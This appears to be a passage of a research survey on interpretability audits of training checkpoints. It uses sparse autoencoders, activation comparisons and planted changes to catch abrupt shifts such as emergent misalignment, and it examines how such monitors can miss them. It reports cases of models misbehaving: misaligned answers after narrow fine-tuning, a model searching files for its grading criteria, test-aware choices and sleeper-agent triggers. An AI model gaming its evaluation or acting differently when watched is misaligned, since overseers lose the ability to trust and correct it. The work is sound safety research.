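Emergent misalignment is the clearest example of a change an auditor would want to catch, because it is hard to predict from the training data how far the bad behaviour will spread. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside those domains, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned.

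These measurements come from finished models, so they show how large the change was but not how quickly it happened. When Nghiem and colleagues monitored fine-tuning through trait directions, their alarm usually went off at the same checkpoint where the dangerous behaviour appeared, but this could also happen if the monitored signal and the behaviour both changed slowly and crossed their thresholds together.

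For a warm-started dictionary, the size of the model's change between the two compared checkpoints matters, not the number of training steps. If an auditor takes a dictionary from the original model and refits it once on the fine-tuned model, that refit has to cover the whole change, even if the model changed gradually over the entire run.

Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. That limitation is about larger models rather than later checkpoints, but the difficulty of extrapolating is the same.

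### Jumps made by the metric and jumps hidden by averages

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities of language models appear suddenly as the models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came from how the abilities were scored. Exact-match accuracy, for instance, gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

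The rate of misaligned answers could mislead in the same way. Let u be the log-odds of a misaligned answer, so that the rate is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and suppose that u rises by exactly 1 between neighbouring checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, u | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Misaligned answers | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |

A researcher who sampled 100 answers per checkpoint would probably see no more than one misaligned answer at each of the first two checkpoints and about 27 at the last. Misalignment would seem to have arrived suddenly near the end, although the log-odds had not jumped. An auditor deciding whether to release the model should still care about the rate of misaligned answers, since that is what users would experience. But the rate alone is poor evidence that the model's internal features changed abruptly.

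A continuous measure helps to distinguish an abrupt change in the model from one created by the metric. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* takes fixed pairs of responses, one misaligned and one aligned, and measures how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned response relative to the other. This requires no new answers from the model. If a researcher computed this measure at every checkpoint and it rose steadily while the rate of misaligned answers jumped, the choice of metric would be the likely cause of the jump. If both jumped together, the choice of metric would not explain it.

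The measure has its own weaknesses. On the ten held-out validation pairs, the average shift was almost the same in all three models, between 0.290 and 0.296, even though one of them gave misaligned answers noticeably more often than the others. Also, the fixed responses came from the medical model, so they may not resemble what the other two would write.

Averaging produces the opposite error, because it can hide abrupt changes. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 1,000 between two checkpoints, the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. A model can abruptly learn thousands of such abilities at different times while its average loss declines smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is no evidence against abrupt changes.

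Researchers can look for hidden jumps by following individual examples. Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded the loss on a million held-out tokens across five pretraining runs and found sudden rises and falls on single tokens at points that recurred from run to run, which is hard to explain as noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed similarly and found concepts that the model had learned abruptly without a visible jump in the overall loss curve.

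The choice of metric therefore explains only some of the reported jumps. Barez and colleagues also cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in internal representations within single training runs, but they consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. A reasonable procedure is to switch to a continuous metric, break it down by example, use more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat the training with other random seeds.

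### How developers compare checkpoints now

The audits that Anthropic has described in most detail don't use warm-started chains. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic fitted one SAE to the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes a model into an assistant. It then applied that SAE to an early post-training checkpoint and to the final model, and doesn't mention refitting it. To check that the SAE transferred, Anthropic confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable.

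For each of several sets of prompts, Anthropic ranked latents by how much their activation had changed on average across all tokens. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those whose activation had increased most. On ordinary pretraining documents, activations hardly changed. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

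It then suppressed these and related directions in the final model. The unmodified model misbehaved on none of 100 tempting prompts, but the rate reached 8–9% when some directions were suppressed. Suppressing the directions of ten random latents caused no misconduct. This is good evidence that the directions matter at the end of training, but it doesn't show whether they had the same effect at the early checkpoint.

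The ranking can also miss rare events. A latent that starts to fire at strength 20 on one token in 1,000 raises its average by only 0.02, while a latent for punctuation that grows by 0.1 on every token would rank well above it. Anthropic found no latents related to deception among those that had changed, but cautions that this does not rule deception out. The comparison also used only two checkpoints, so it could not show when the changes it found occurred.

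Anthropic partly covered these gaps with a method that needs no dictionary. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

When α is above zero, the model's text shows more of whatever changed between the two versions. Amplified versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test. The method can expose a change that no latent represents, but only if the change affects the scores.

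For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic again fitted an SAE to a single post-training checkpoint, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. During post-training, it periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the top 1% of a calibration set, then filtered out harmless cases, such as fiction about deception. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score it. Using the maximum instead of the average makes the monitor much more sensitive to brief events, but the SAE must still have a latent for the concept.

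Anthropic has also begun to use tools without numbered latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method contributed to the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A new concept doesn't need a free latent, because the description can use any words. But both copies start from the model under study, and for Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained the describer from an earlier version. An outdated describer could describe an unfamiliar activation in familiar terms. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, and trusts concepts more when they recur across several tokens.

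Some comparisons use released models instead of checkpoints. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Differences like this could reflect changes in how well the tools read each model, as well as changes in the models.

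Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms to safety work meant to have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch trouble by reading their text. Tools that translate activations into words already support monitors in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

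### What a warm-started chain would get wrong

A warm-started chain would make a fast rotation look gradual. The dictionary would eventually catch up during a long pretraining run, but a fine-tuning run might end first. If a feature's direction turned by 90° and each refit covered a tenth of the remaining angle, the decoder direction after five refits would still have a cosine of about 0.8 with the feature's old direction, so a threshold of 0.7 would count the feature as unchanged.

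Blurring can also obscure the order of events. If the model's behaviour and the feature changed at the same checkpoint, the latent would lag several refits behind, and an auditor might conclude that the feature had changed too late to cause the change in behaviour. A fixed dictionary avoids this error because the old latent's activation would drop at the right checkpoint.

The chain would miss a new feature if no latent learned to represent it. A latent learns nothing from tokens on which it is inactive, so only latents that already fire on the feature's tokens can learn it. Suppose the new feature appears 150 times in a refit on 15 million tokens, always on tokens where a latent for legal language is also active. If that latent fires on 10,000 tokens in all, only 1.5% of its training signal comes from the new feature, and its direction will barely move. Restarting dead latents on badly reconstructed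 tokens would give the feature another chance to be learned. Without restarts, a latent might not learn the feature until several checkpoints later, which would make the feature seem to appear too late in the chain, or training might end before any latent learned it.

A researcher is more likely to notice the omission if they measure reconstruction error on the prompts where behaviour changed instead of on ordinary text. A high error there would show that the dictionary was missing something, though not what.

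A new feature would get the wrong label if an old latent in the chain switched to it. Suppose latent 812 was labeled "apologies" at an early checkpoint and later began firing where the model covers up a mistake. An auditor who tracked latents by index and kept the old label would see "apologies" becoming more active and might take it for politeness. Rereading the passages that activate the latent most at every checkpoint would correct the label, as it did when Xu and colleagues found latents whose meanings had shifted.

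Fresh passages don't help if the model has put an old feature to a new use. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that induction heads can turn into function vector heads, which represent the task shown by a few examples in the prompt. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no clear correlation between a latent's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation over post-training. When Anthropic strengthened a latent for unsafe and risky code in a transcript where the model had been searching for login credentials, the model more often stopped and refused. A rise in that latent's activity between two checkpoints could therefore mean that the model had become more reckless or more cautious.

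## Tests that show whether a tool would miss an abrupt change

A stable series of dictionaries is reassuring only if the tool would have detected an abrupt change. Auditors can check this by measuring change in ways that refitting can't influence, or by making a known change and seeing whether the tool detects it.

### Scoring the old dictionary before refitting

An abrupt change in the model should make the previous checkpoint's dictionary fit badly, and a refit then repairs the fit. The auditor should therefore measure the error before refitting. Let E(S, A) be the unexplained variance when dictionary S reconstructs activations A. On the same text at both checkpoints,

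rise in error = E(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ) − E(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

The test requires no training. Both terms use the same dictionary, so on the same hardware any difference between them comes from the model. If the error usually rises by about 0.01 between neighbouring checkpoints but once rises by 0.09, the checkpoint where it jumps is worth investigating, even if a refit brings the error back to normal.

The error can also rise because the new activations are harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. Gupte and colleagues isolate the cost of an outdated dictionary by subtracting the error of the best possible one:

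staleness = E(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ) − E(best dictionary for Aₜ, Aₜ)

Gupte and colleagues prove that, for an autoencoder without sparsity, staleness grows as the subspace that matters for reconstruction turns away from the old one. Staleness is measured against the best dictionary, which an auditor would have to approximate with a refitted one. If the refit was too short, the audit would understate staleness. In Gemma-2-2B, the frozen dictionary stayed accurate at an early layer through five generations of synthetic text but became much less accurate at a late one, so the auditor should test several layers. The study compared whole generations of training, so using the rise in error as an alarm within a warm-started chain remains a proposal.

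A further step shows whether the dictionary's encoder or decoder is out of date. Choi and colleagues held trained decoders fixed and replaced each encoder's output with latent activations found by 50 rounds of optimisation per sample. On artificial data, this helped considerably when the decoder directions were accurate but could not make up for inaccurate ones. At a new checkpoint, the encoder would be the likely problem if the same procedure removed the error, and the decoder directions would be if the error remained.

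An average over all tokens can hide a rise in unexplained variance on a few of them. Suppose a new feature appears on 150 of 15 million tokens and raises unexplained variance on those tokens from 0.15 to 0.40. If those tokens vary about as much as the rest, the overall figure rises by only 0.0000025. The auditor should therefore also score the dictionary on text chosen for its relevance to safety. The test would still miss the earlier case of two features that swap directions.

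Scores taken after the refit cannot replace these tests. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts nearly matched fully trained ones, even in how little their reconstructions changed the model's predictions.

### Reaching one checkpoint from both sides

A chain of short refits that runs forwards through training shows a jump too late, while one that runs backwards shows it too early because it starts from dictionaries fitted to checkpoints after the jump. The auditor can run both and compare the two dictionaries at each checkpoint. The table uses the earlier example in which a parameter's best value jumps from 0 to 1 and each refit covers a tenth of the remaining distance.

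| Checkpoint | 3 before jump | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Backward chain | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Each chain alone shows a slow transition, but the gap between them peaks at the jump. If the best value had instead drifted steadily by v per checkpoint, each chain would eventually lag by 9v and the gap would stay at 18v. A peak therefore suggests an abrupt change, and a flat gap suggests a gradual one.

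The auditor repeats some refits from the same start with different seeds to find out how much of the gap is noise. If the gap is much larger than the differences between those repeats, the result depends on the starting point.

Xu and colleagues ran chains in both directions but compared only the shapes of the curves. Bricken and colleagues brought one dictionary to the same end point by two routes, and researchers who repeated that experiment noticed that some latents with the same number ended up with different meanings. None of these groups measured the gap at successive checkpoints, so that part of the test is a proposal.

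Agreement between the chains doesn't show that either is right. If the backward chain starts from the forward chain's last dictionary, a latent that never moved in one may never move in the other. Starting the backward chain from a cold fit avoids this, but the auditor then has to match latents between the chains, which is noisy. For the Pythia-410M chain, the backward run would take about 800 million tokens with a shared dictionary, or 1.1 billion with its own cold start.

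### Varying the refit budget

If a short refit is holding latents in place, a longer one should let them move. At a few checkpoints, the auditor refits from the same starting point with, say, 1, 4 and 16 times the usual budget and checks whether reported stability falls. With SAE-Track's usual 15 million tokens, the three refits take 315 million tokens per checkpoint, about as many as it takes to train the first dictionary in the chain.

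Noise also moves latents further in a longer refit, even if the model has not changed, so the auditor needs a null step at each budget. The table uses the earlier example, in which a parameter has a curvature of 0.01 and its best value has just jumped by 1.

| Steps in the refit | Movement caused by the jump | Typical movement caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
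| 16,000 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reported stability would fall with the budget whether or not the jump had happened, so the evidence for the jump is the extra movement compared with the null step. Averaging over several seeds makes this difference easier to see.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* lists a sweep over the number of training passes, so at least one study of warm-started dictionaries has varied the amount of training. The sweep should probably cover a wide range, because in Liu's results on unchanged models, directions kept settling for about fifty times longer than the loss took to level off. Results that plateau across the sweep could still be inaccurate, because the refit may have settled on a solution that more training can't improve but that a cold start would never have reached.

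### Comparing activations without a dictionary

The auditor can also compare the activations directly. Let A and B hold the activations for the same tokens at two checkpoints, with one row per token. The auditor subtracts the average from each, scales each so that its squared entries add up to 1, and finds the rotation that aligns them best, as researchers do with word embeddings. The remaining mismatch is

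residual = 2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ's are the singular values of BᵀA. A residual of zero means that the two sets differ only by a rotation or reflection, so turning the whole representation raises no alarm.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much damage occurs before such measures detect it. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, starting with those of least variance. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to the level shown.

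| Measure | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 97% | 63% |
| Best rotation | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The last measure was the most sensitive but responded too strongly to the seed. It placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. The best rotation was a reasonable compromise. An auditor could use a lower threshold than Ding and colleagues did, because neighbouring checkpoints come from the same training run and should normally differ much less than models trained from different seeds.

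The rotation should be fitted on one set of tokens and the residual measured on another, so that the fit can't lower the residual by matching chance patterns. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of how training on two languages affects a model's representations, tested its alignments on held-out concepts at checkpoints 500 steps apart. It found a difference at the first checkpoint, and the difference remained under a looser map that could also stretch the space.

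This approach is weakest for small changes. If a feature accounts for 0.1% of the variance, turning its direction by 90° can raise the residual by at most 0.002. Simple cosine similarity can also hide a change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that after Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, its layer 22 activations had an average cosine of 0.960 with the originals, while the latent activations from a frozen dictionary had a cosine of only 0.557. A cosine of 0.96 allows a perpendicular change equal to 28% of the activation's length. The frozen dictionary may also exaggerate the change, because a small shift can push many latents across their activation thresholds.

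More than half of the fall in latent similarity came in the first 400 examples. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) found a similar early burst of change without a dictionary, using a method that describes the shape of a cloud of activations, such as its clusters and loops. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this shape changed most during a brief period early in alignment fine-tuning and then settled quickly. Any tool would miss such a burst if the checkpoints were widely spaced.

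The two kinds of measure fail differently, so it makes sense to run them together. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) does this during fine-tuning, tracking both the angles between activation subspaces and changes in the latents of pretrained SAEs.

### Repeating the same intervention

To see whether the model still uses a feature the same way, the auditor adds or removes the same direction at both checkpoints and compares the effects on the same prompts. Random directions serve as a control.

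Kassem and colleagues did this with an original model and a version fine-tuned to believe a false claim about baking. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it accepted the claim after the researchers added the latent's vector. In the models with emergent misalignment, adding the vector worsened the original model's behavior more than subtracting it improved the fine-tuned model's. An auditor who only added or only subtracted the vector could therefore misjudge how much a feature matters.

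The test suits a shortlist of latents because it needs many model runs for each one. It can't find a change in a feature that nobody thought to test.

### Planting a known change

None of these tests measures how often the tool misses a change. For that, the auditor needs changes with known timing. One way is to edit the activations before the tool receives them. Choose two perpendicular directions u and v of length one, and let a = x·u and b = x·v be an activation's coordinates along them. From one checkpoint onwards, replace these with

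a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ

b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

and leave the rest of the activation alone. With φ = 90°, a feature that lay along u now lies along v. The auditor then runs the usual chain and counts how often the tool reports the change at the right checkpoint. To imitate a new feature, the auditor can add a new direction to the activations on chosen tokens.

Another test is to splice in a distant checkpoint, for example by following step 20,000 with step 60,000 as though they were consecutive. This produces a large jump made of changes that really occurred during training. The auditor knows when the jump happened but not which latents should have responded. Returning to step 21,000 afterwards would test whether the tool can detect a brief change.

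Both methods are proposals for dictionaries, although word-embedding research has simulated changes of meaning on the same principle. The closest published tests on language models use fine-tuning to plant a behaviour. Kassem and colleagues' method found a relevant latent in all ten of their models, while a crosscoder with latents reserved for shared features did so in six. Kassem and colleagues call the four failures false positives, but they are misses, because the crosscoder failed to find a real change. The difference between the methods could also be due to chance. They differed on only four models, and if they were equally good, all four would favour the same method one time in eight.

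Scoring can introduce further errors. In one of Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agents, Claude failed to flag the latent that had moved most, because the trigger came just before the excerpts it received. The auditor should decide what counts as a detection before running the test.

Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

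p ≈ 3/n

so no misses in n planted changes leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. For ten trials the approximation gives 30%, and the exact bound is 26%. Getting the bound down to 5% takes about 60 planted changes, and 1% takes about 300. Sixty rotations planted in a single refit don't count as 60 independent trials, because they share the same seed and data.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

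A tool that flagged every latent would never miss a change, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Nghiem and colleagues provide a real example from their monitors for emergent misalignment. Four of them raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe checkpoints, or 5 of 251, but they detected very different shares of the 217 dangerous ones:

| Information given to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints detected |
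|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 98.2% |
| Movement along the seven main directions of change | 82.0% |
| Movement along seven directions fitted to predict misalignment | 80.2% |
| Total size of the movement | 76.0% |

A monitor based on a single direction for an "evil" persona detected 96.3% but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so Nghiem and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs. The trait directions missed 1.8%, with an interval of 0.4–3.6%.

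For a warm-started dictionary, the auditor would use null steps to set the threshold at the amount of movement that only 1% of unchanged latents exceed. The auditor would then plant changes and count how many cause movement above that threshold. The earlier model of a refit, with 1,000 steps and a jump of 1, shows what might happen if the noise follows a bell curve and the auditor measures movement in the direction of the planted change.

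| Curvature | Movement caused by the jump | Typical noise | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2% |

With 60 planted changes in each group, the tool would find about 60, 46 and 1 of them. The overall detection rate would be 59%, which doesn't match the rate in any group, so an auditor should report results separately for common and rare latents. If the tool missed no changes in the common latents, their miss rate would be below about 5% by the 3/n rule, but that bound wouldn't apply to the rare ones.

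The false-alarm rate also needs to be lower for larger dictionaries. At a rate of 1%, a dictionary of 10,000 latents produces about 100 false alarms per checkpoint. If 50 features had changed and the tool detected 76% of them, only 38 of about 138 alarms would be genuine.

### Why planted changes may be easier to find

If an auditor plants a change by rotating one of the dictionary's own directions, the changed feature already has a latent active on the right tokens, which a real new feature may lack. Planted changes also tend to be large and isolated, whereas a real change may be partial and coincide with many others.

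Fine-tuning a model on narrow data gives tools a different advantage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrow quirks, of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues used. The average change in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only prompt the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces.

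Realistic data can also make the behaviour harder to see. Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When only a small share of the advice was bad, emergent misalignment still occurred but was much rarer. A tool's perfect score on heavily contaminated models is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary post-training run.

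Auditors can make the test harder by planting both small and large changes, on both rare and common tokens, and along directions the dictionary doesn't contain. A colleague should choose which checkpoints to alter, so that the person reading the results doesn't know where to look. Even then, the detection rates will probably overstate how often the tool would catch a real abrupt change.

### Combining the tests

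The approach that takes the least compute is to calculate the pre-refit error and the rotation residual at every checkpoint, before the usual refit. *Crosscoding Through Time* used a similar first step, correlating activations between all pairs of checkpoints to decide where to fit its crosscoders. When either measure suggests an abrupt change, the auditor runs longer refits, compares forward and backward chains around that checkpoint, and tests the most changed latents by intervention. Separate fits at a few randomly chosen checkpoints where neither measure suggested a change would show whether the two measures are missing any.

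No published audit has run this whole procedure, so its error rates are unknown. Two tests that each have a false-alarm rate of 1% have a combined rate of at most 2%. Misses are harder to predict, because both tests may miss the same changes. Suppose the first test detects 70% of planted changes and the second detects 50%. Together they detect 85% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if the second finds nothing that the first misses. If the follow-up tests then confirm 90% of those detections, the whole procedure detects about 77% of planted changes in the first case and 63% in the second. The auditor should therefore run the full procedure on planted changes instead of multiplying the separate rates.

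These rates may not carry over to another model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors from smaller models to Qwen 14B, their main type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on Qwen 14B's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Only one of the remaining datasets outside harmful advice caused misalignment in all four models, and leaving it out of calibration raised the miss rate to 68.0%.

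| Test | Error it catches | Extra cost | Main blind spot | Published or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-refit error | A change that refitting would absorb | Reconstruction only | Swapped directions, and rare features in an average | Published between model versions; proposed as an alarm within a chain |
| Two-direction comparison | Dependence on the starting point | About one more chain | Both chains may share an error | Backward chains published; gap at each checkpoint proposed |
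| Budget sweep | Refits that are too short | 21 times one refit for budgets of 1, 4 and 16 | A poor solution that longer training can't leave | Published |
| Planted changes | Missed changes, with an estimated rate | Many refits | Real changes may be harder to find | Fine-tuned models published; rotation and splicing proposed |
| Dictionary-free comparison | A broad reorganisation of activations | One alignment per pair of checkpoints | Small or rare features | Published |
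| Repeated intervention | A change in how the model uses a feature | Many model runs per latent | Features that nobody tests | Published |
| Null step | Invented drift | One refit per repetition | A tool that hardly moves will pass | Published |
| Separate fits | Continuity inherited from an earlier dictionary | A full fit per checkpoint | Refitting noise looks like births and deaths | Published |
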